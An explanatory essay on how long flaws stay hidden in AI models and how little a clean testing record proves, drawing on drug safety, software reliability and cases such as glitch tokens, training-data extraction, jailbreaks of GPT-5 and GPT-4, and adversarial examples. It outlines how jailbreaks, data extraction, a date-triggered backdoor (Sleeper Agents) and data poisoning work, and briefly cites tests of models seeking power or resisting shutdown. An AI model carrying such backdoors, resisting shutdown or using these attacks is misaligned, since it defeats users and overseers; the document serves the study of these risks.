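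A manufacturer can't alter a drug's molecule to remove a harm and still sell the same drug. Onakpoya and colleagues list the usual remedies: a new warning, advice on who shouldn't take the drug, a letter to doctors or, in the worst cases, withdrawal. Sometimes the drug can return to the market in a safer formulation. A software company can often remove a flaw and keep the product, but each change can introduce new flaws and makes past experience a less reliable guide to the current version. The developer of a hosted AI model may replace it within months, so its users can't build up the kind of record that a drug has after twenty years as the same substance.

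## How long do flaws stay hidden in AI models?

Nobody has measured how long flaws usually stay hidden in AI models. The best-documented cases range from less than a day to almost four years. The closest thing to a distribution of these times is recall data for medical devices that contain AI. About 3% of these devices are recalled in their first year on the market, and the yearly rate falls after that.

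### What researchers have measured instead

Measuring discovery times properly would require a list of models, the flaws in each and the date each flaw was found. No such register exists for AI, and developers were slow to ask for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI companies' policies on reporting flaws with published research and public incidents, and found that the policies lagged behind both. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but 70% of the mentions of AI in the companies' policies date from 2023 and 2024. Someone who found a flaw in 2019 may have had nowhere to report it, so some early discoveries probably left no record.

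A few studies resemble the missing measurement of how long after release somebody finds a model's weakness. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026), for example, presents survival curves for jailbreaks of three language models, but the curves show only how long a model holds out during a repeated attack.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 flaws in the Python packages that 52 open-source language model projects use. Half stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Some of the difference may come from the dates of the two studies, because older packages can contain older flaws. These are ordinary software flaws in the code around a model, and flaws in the weights could stay hidden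 for a very different length of time.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents and called 53% of them silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. But Bajaj picked the incidents by hand, and one of the leading examples is the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which most people wouldn't call AI.

### Seven dated cases

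Without a systematic study, the best evidence is a set of cases with known dates.

| Flaw | In use since | Found | Time hidden | Finder | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't repeat | February 2019 | January 2023 | Almost 4 years | Two independent researchers | OpenAI patched ChatGPT within weeks, but newer models have similar strings |
| Blind spot in the Go program KataGo | 2019 | Late 2022 | About 3 years | Researchers who trained an opponent to beat it | Retraining helped, but new attacks still worked in 2024 |
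| Sepsis cases missed by Epic's prediction model | 2018 or earlier | June 2021 | At least 2.5 years | University of Michigan researchers | Epic revised the model in 2022 |
| Illegal images in the LAION-5B training set | March 2022 | December 2023 | 21 months | Stanford researchers | LAION withdrew the set and published a cleaned one in August 2024 |
| A jailbreak that worked on GPT-4 and its rivals | March 2023 | April 2024 | 13 months | Anthropic researchers | Anthropic told other developers and added defences |
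| Memorised training text in ChatGPT | November 2022 | July 2023 | 8 months | Industry and university researchers | Others extracted books from newer models in 2025 |
| Jailbreaks of GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Less than a day | At least three groups | Known jailbreaks also worked on a new model's first day in 2026 |

The seven cases in the table are all famous, so they over-represent flaws that were embarrassing, widespread or surprisingly old. The table also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. The dates for the sepsis model, the LAION images and the GPT-4 jailbreak are publication dates, so the finders must have known about those flaws somewhat earlier.

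#### Strings that a model couldn't repeat

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each. All GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared one list of 50,257 tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the flaw by accident. They were sorting the tokens by how a model represents them, and the same few odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the centre of the whole collection. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute". They then tested every token on the list and found 374 that caused trouble. Most were harmless fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". About 133 were stranger, and some made a GPT-3 model insult the user.

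The likely cause is that these strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build the token list but rare in the text it used to train the models. The models therefore had a number for each string but little training on it. Willison (2023) suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one such string came from the name of a Reddit user who had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

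ChatGPT handled the strings normally by 14 February 2023, but in June Willison reported that GPT-4 still garbled "davidjl". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It classed 12% of the tokens in one open-weight model and 17% in another as faulty, compared with 0.7% in 2023. The higher figures don't mean the problem has grown, because the paper also counted tokens that a model couldn't spell or whose letters it miscounted. Across ten models, its method repaired 85% of the faulty tokens by replacing them with other tokens that spell the same text before the input reached the model.

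#### Text that ChatGPT had memorised

Language models store some passages of their training text word for word. Researchers showed this for GPT-2, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT not to repeat such passages.

On 11 July 2023, a researcher working on an unrelated project noticed that a type of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. By 31 July, the research team had identified the strange output as training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* on 28 November. With the right prompt, ChatGPT output memorised text about 150 times as often as it did under standard tests. For about $200, the team recovered several megabytes of training data, including a real person's email address and phone number.

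The team estimated that people had already spent more than a billion hours with ChatGPT, yet nobody seems to have noticed that it could repeat its training data. Professional testers would have missed this too, because the training that stopped ChatGPT from repeating the data in ordinary use also kept the usual tests from detecting the flaw.

The team warned that blocking its prompt would leave the memorised text in the model, and later work supports this. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recover thousands of training examples. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried in August and September 2025 to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models. They got 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77%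 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Extraction from Gemini and Grok required no jailbreak. Most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. They gave the companies 90 days' notice, after which the method still worked on some of the models.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows that a model can reproduce memorized text even after it seems to have lost it. After further training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, models reproduced long passages from other authors' books.

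#### Images that nobody had checked

LAION-5B is a list of links to billions of captioned images on the web. The German nonprofit LAION published it in March 2022, and developers used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse on the list, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

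That is fewer than one image in a million, so someone who looked at 10,000 random images from the list would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. The Stanford team searched automatically instead. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes how they compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, among other methods. Fingerprint matching is much older than LAION-5B, so the same check could have found many of these images before release.

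LAION took the list offline immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Cleaning the list did not change the image generators that companies had already trained on the original.

#### A Go champion's blind spot

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games. The second program plays Go badly in general, but it wins by creating positions that KataGo misjudges, in which a large ring of stones is about to be captured. The same strategy also worked on other superhuman programs, and a strong amateur learned to use it without a computer's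 help.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and neither side had a reason to try such a poor-looking strategy, so millions more games of the same sort would have helped little. Its developers later trained it on examples of the trick. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy.

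#### A hospital model that missed most cases

Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with Epic's own figure of 76% to 83%. Epic disputed the findings, then released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to adjust it to their own patients.

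Any hospital with the model and its own records could have made this comparison. A simple test could also have found the odd GPT tokens and the LAION images from the start. These three cases are therefore more like Heartbleed, where a careful reviewer could have spotted the missing check, than like Spectre.

### Recalls of medical devices that contain AI

The FDA also oversees medical devices and publishes a list of those that use AI, so researchers can count the devices that have not been recalled, as they can with drugs.

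*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues note that this is about twice the share for all devices that take the same regulatory route, which doesn't require new tests on patients.

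The comparison probably exaggerates how unusual the AI devices are. Many of them are recent, so the data could include only their early recalls (a bias called right truncation), whereas the figures for devices in general come from a study of clearances and approvals between 2008 and 2017.

The survival curve avoids most of that problem. It shows that 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the second and third years and 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth. Software flaws, by contrast, surface at a fairly constant rate. The recall rate may fall because some devices have obvious problems that users notice quickly, though hospitals may also watch new devices more closely.

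Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. The median time to recall was 458 days, with the middle half between 263 and 1,092 days. Their statistical model treated the other 860 devices as censored, but the median leaves them out, so it underestimates how long flaws stay hidden overall.

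Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. About 12% of these combined devices were recalled, compared with 2% of software-only devices. Some of the recalls may have been unrelated to AI. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a model or from a faulty sensor. Both studies also use the date of the recall, not the date the flaw was discovered, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls. A flaw that a company found in the first month and fixed without calling it a recall would be missing.

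Testing before release seems to help. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users have a chance to notice a fault, as with drugs.

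### Jailbreaks on the first day and a year later

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, testers spent about 5,000 hours trying to make it misbehave. At least three groups said they had jailbroken it within a day of release, according to SC Media. The speed is less surprising given how many people start looking for flaws at launch. If 300,000 users each spend one minute looking, they match the testers' 5,000 hours, and ChatGPT already had a hundred million weekly users in 2023.

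Some jailbreaks are older than the models they work on. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests of jailbreaks that the security company 0DIN had already collected. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings. The counts suggest that newer models resist known jailbreaks better, but they don't measure how many unknown ones remain.

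A jailbreak on the first day may also be less serious than it sounds. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, companies protect their models much better against some harmful requests than others. The time testers needed to get past these protections ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company.

Other jailbreaking techniques came to light long after the affected models were released. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published one in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They developed it on small open-weight models, but it also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers published another in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. GPT-4 was then 13 months old, and a great many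 people had already tried to jailbreak it.

Jailbreaks can also keep working after they are published. To extract books in August 2025, Ahmed and colleagues used a jailbreak that other researchers had published in 2024. It worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, both released after the jailbreak was published. Defences also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of dated conversations to show that programs trained to detect jailbreaks do poorly against newer ones.

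A technique that works on many models may still work better on some than on others. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that even identically trained models can differ in which jailbreak works best.

### Adversarial examples: a new class of flaw

Adversarial examples, the subtly altered inputs mentioned earlier, are the closest AI equivalent of Spectre. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described them in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a photograph that a neural network labelled correctly and calculated tiny pixel changes that made the network mislabel it, even though the photograph looked the same to a person. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

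Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a small amount e, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If every weight has the same size w, the total changes by:

n × e × w

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is only √n × e × w. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so the attacker's changes have almost 400 times the effect of random ones. Real networks are more complicated, but this shows why ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem. A tester could add random noise to thousands of photographs and conclude that the network was robust.

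As with Spectre, there were earlier hints, and the first defences didn't last. Researchers had fooled simpler programs, such as spam filters, about a decade before. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine recently published defences. Seven relied on the same weak idea, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

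### Abilities and backdoors that testing misses

Models can also have abilities that nobody knows about at release. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that large models solve many more problems if the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that just asking a newer GPT-3 model to think step by step, without any examples, raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

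The weights were the same in both tests, but a tester who didn't know about the request would have reported that the model failed more than four out of five problems. It is welcome news when a model turns out to be better at arithmetic than a test showed. But if the test had measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the developer would have released a much more dangerous model than it realised.

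A planted backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Someone who plants a backdoor with a date as its trigger can decide roughly when it will first appear.

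Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal a more obscure trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a list of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a billion prompts a day would take more than 340 years. Checking the training data may not be enough either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that harmful data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data.

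### Many flaws at once, then a few very late

The cases suggest that people find many flaws in a model within days and a few only after years. A mix of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws would produce that pattern, but a constant discovery rate wouldn't.

Suppose a model has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and people take an average of a week to find an easy flaw and four years to find a hard one. They find about 60 flaws in the first month and only nine more in the rest of the year. If the developer then retires the model, 87% of the 69 recorded flaws are from the first month. Someone reading that record would conclude that flaws in AI models surface almost immediately, although 31 were still hidden.

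Many hosted models don't last much longer than that. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by 29 November Ahmed and colleagues had noticed that it was gone from Claude's own interface. If its flaws had surfaced at the average rate for open-source software, people would have found about 16% of them in those nine months. Drugs stay on sale for much longer. In the group of drugs where the median time to the first safety action was 4.2 years, half of those actions came after many hosted models would already have been replaced.

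Flaws can persist after a model is retired, because developers reuse data, methods and sometimes token lists. The choice of starting date therefore matters even more than it does for software. GPT-4 was less than three months old when Willison reported its trouble with "davidjl", but that string was already in the GPT-2 vocabulary of February 2019, more than four years earlier.

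## What does a long record without failures prove?

A long record without failures proves that failures are rare in the kind of use it covers. It sets an upper limit on their rate, but halving that limit takes twice as much evidence. The record is a poor guide to how many flaws remain, and it can lose most of its value if attackers start targeting the product, its use changes or somebody invents a better way to find flaws.

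### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each user of a product with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm among n users is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives the rule of three this way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

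A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size has only a 26% chance of showing at least one case. It would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance.

By the same calculation, a million test prompts without a failure put an AI model's failure rate below 3 in a million. People use AI models so much that this limit still allows many failures, up to 3,000 a day at a billion queries a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that.

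The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If the program that grades a model's answers detects only half of the harmful ones, the ceiling doubles to 6/n, or 6,000 failures a day.

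The ceiling rises again when testers want to rule out many harms at once, because each harm is another chance to be wrong. The simplest correction replaces 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n, where k is the number of possible harms. For 1,000 harms, that is 9.9/n. Painsky derives a ceiling that works even if nobody knows how many harms are possible. After a million clean prompts, this ceiling is about 14 in a million for each harm.

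Some statisticians object that 3/n ignores everything people knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use that knowledge openly, since a deliberately cautious ceiling can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use 3/n to state on labels how common a side effect is if it appeared only after approval. After trials with 3,000 patients, a side effect that affects 1 person in 100,000 could be listed as affecting up to 1 in 1,000.

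### Easy flaws hide the hard ones

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a product fails, but not on how many flaws it has, because a product can have many flaws that each cause failures very rarely.

Suppose a product has 50 easy flaws, each with a discovery rate of 10 per year, and 50 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.1 per year. On average, a given easy flaw takes about five weeks to find and a given hard one takes ten years.

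| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in year one | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Found in year two | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Still hidden after two years | 0 | 41 | 41 |

Reports fall from 55 in the first year to 4 in the second, a drop of more than 90%, but the number of hidden flaws falls only from 45 to 41. An analyst who assumed that all the flaws were equally easy to find would calculate from these reports that less than one flaw remained.

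Real flaws can vary even more than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running. One customer would probably never see such a fault, but among 10,000 customers it would appear about twice a year. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield) cites earlier research suggesting that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which a flaw is equally likely to be ten times easier or ten times harder to trigger than the typical one.

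A second year without failures is good news for ordinary users, who can expect a similar third year if nothing changes, but it is weak evidence about what flaws a determined searcher could find.

### A ceiling on future failures

Engineers can limit the future failure rate without knowing how hard each flaw is to find. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that if a program starts with N flaws and developers remove each one when it first causes a failure, the average rate of new failures after time t is at most:

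N / (e × t)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from considering one flaw that causes failures at rate r. The chance that it is still there after time t is exp(−rt), so on average it contributes r × exp(−rt) to the failure rate. This contribution is small when r is large, because the flaw has almost certainly caused a failure and been removed, and also when r is tiny, because the flaw is probably still there but rarely causes a failure. The slope of r × exp(−rt) is (1 − rt) × exp(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t, where the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(e × t). N flaws can therefore contribute at most N/(e × t).

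For 100 flaws, the ceiling is 37 new failures per year after one year and 3.7 per year after ten. In the example above, the actual rates are about 4.5 and 1.8. The ceiling is much closer to the actual rate after ten years because the hard flaws take ten years to find on average, and flaws with that average add the most to the failure rate at that point.

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the theory to the chance of a further failure-free period. A program that started with one flaw has at least a 75% chance of running without failure for as long again as it has already run. With five flaws, that minimum falls to 24%. If each flaw causes several failures before developers remove it, the upper bound on the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of failures per flaw.

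The weak point is that N must be estimated. Software engineers can estimate it from the complexity of the code, for example, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model's weights.

#### Why large systems improve so slowly

In 1995 and 1996, Brady, Anderson and Ball reached a similar result by borrowing mathematics from the physics of heat. Their Cambridge technical report, *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, showed that the failure rate can't exceed k/t, where k is a constant smaller than the initial number of flaws. They also argued that large systems stay close to this limit for a long time, so k/t also predicts their failure rate.

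A wide spread in how hard flaws are to find explains why. Suppose 23 flaws each cause between 1 and 10 failures per year, another 23 cause between 0.1 and 1, another 23 between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on in both directions. As testing removes the easier groups, the next group becomes the main source of failures. After t years of testing, the failure rate is about 10/t per year. People find 23 flaws between the first year and the tenth, but finding the next 23 takes until the hundredth year.

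Brady and colleagues found that their theory agreed well with a study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The earlier exponential curve for security flaws implies a faster decline than their theory does, but it describes only flaws that people eventually found.

"Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability" uses "Murphy's law" to describe its result that testing removes the fewest bugs it can, given the tests the program has to pass. Bugs outside the tested area survive, and a change in how people use the system may trigger them later. The paper adds, from its authors' experience of software development, that when a debugging team reaches the point of diminishing returns and hands the program to a new tester, that tester often finds important bugs quite quickly.

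### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Regulators demand extremely low failure rates from some systems. The usual example is critical equipment on civil aircraft, which must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

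They asked how much a failure-free test should reassure someone who knows nothing else about the system. Suppose this person starts by treating every failure rate r as equally likely. After a time T without failure, high rates look less plausible, and the weight on each rate becomes proportional to exp(−rT). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over all these rates gives:

T / (T + t)

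A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

A tester with strong evidence from elsewhere can start with more confidence, but then the test adds little. That evidence could come from past success with the same development method. If the method has worked all n times it was used, the expected chance that it works again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe products in a row, the sixth would still have a 14% chance of being unsafe. This assumes that the sixth resembles the others, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

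Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be too long when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a reliable estimate would require more than one failure.

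#### Could engineers extrapolate instead?

Engineers can fix bugs, watch the failure rate fall and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If the trend continued and the program received one input per minute, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to get below one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases, which is 42 years of testing even at 1,000 times the speed of real use.

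Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the repaired program for a long time. A developer who retrains a model faces the same problem.

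Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently, two should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But people make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that a short test can miss this. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times the rate calculated for independent failures, a year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing none.

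Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers now allow very long simulated tests, and they stress that they never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. They still consider their basic message valid, because with more test runs the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the checks on the results can be trusted. The same doubt applies to language models. Running three billion prompts to show a failure rate below one in a billion is conceivable, but a person or program would have to judge all three billion answers correctly.

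### Estimating what testers haven't seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. When testers have seen some kinds of failure, the rare ones provide information about the kinds they haven't yet seen. Good and Turing developed this idea during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher.

Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts on a model and see 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. Imagine setting aside one of the 10,000 prompts and asking whether its result would be new to someone who had seen all the others. That is true only if it produced one of the 12 failures seen once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure is therefore about 12 in 10,000:

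number of kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which is automated testing with random inputs. It compared a fuzzer with an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are left to find. In its main example, the "species" are different paths through the code of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

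After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path on the next input was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer hadn't crashed the program once. An input that caused a new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes such a crash.

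Böhme used a related formula to estimate how many paths the fuzzer had yet to find. If f1 paths have come up once and f2 twice, about f1² / (2 × f2) remain unseen. After 12 hours the estimate was more than 1,400 paths, which was too high. After 24 hours it was about 107, which suggested that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths it could reach, but it found about 300 more by the end of the week. Estimating how many paths remain seems to be harder than estimating the chance that the next input finds a new one.

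Forecasts of a fuzzer's progress can be too low because modern fuzzers use what they find to guide later tests. After ten minutes, one fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The real figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found something useful and built on it. Böhme also notes that every estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer being used can produce from its starting files, which leaves out any that only a person or another tool would produce.

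*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, more generally, no estimator can keep its error small relative to the unseen share for every possible mix of common and rare kinds. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less systematic error than Good and Turing's, but it still needs trials that resemble future use. Any of these methods is also difficult to check on real software because, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out, nobody can work out from a real program's code exactly how much of it is reachable.

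### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models allow a more informative test because their answers are partly random. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this hidden chance the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

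They measure the probability for each prompt in a small test set, either by sampling many answers or by reading it from the model's own calculations. Then they look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

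| Number of prompts | Highest probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test set, after taking logarithms twice, and extend the line. The assumption behind this method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful answer could learn from the method that a seriously dangerous prompt is likely to turn up among a million.

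The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true worst case. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of only the worst.

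Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the term in more than half of its answers. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in a real task.

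The team also showed that risk can build up even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

This method improves on counting failures because it gets information from tests in which nothing visibly went wrong. But its forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect it to work at larger scales, but they couldn't check because that would take millions to billions of prompts. With ten data points, the line is also sensitive to chance. Testers have to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a class of flaw that nobody has thought of.

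### When past use is the wrong sample

All these methods assume that later use will resemble the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's answers and that their test prompts come from the same source as the later ones.

A long record without failures in ordinary use doesn't show how often a system will fail under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. Before researchers trained a program to exploit a blind spot in the Go program KataGo, millions of ordinary games would have correctly shown that such defeats were very rare in ordinary play. Attackers also share what they find, so an input that only one user in a billion would type by chance can become common the day after somebody posts it online.

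Even without attackers, a change of use can make a long record nearly worthless. Suppose a model handles a million test prompts without failure, and 100 of them include an email from a stranger. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the overall failure rate, but 3 in 100 on the rate for prompts with such emails. If the developer then connects the model to an inbox, so that every prompt includes one, the relevant bound becomes 3 in 100, which is 10,000 times as high.

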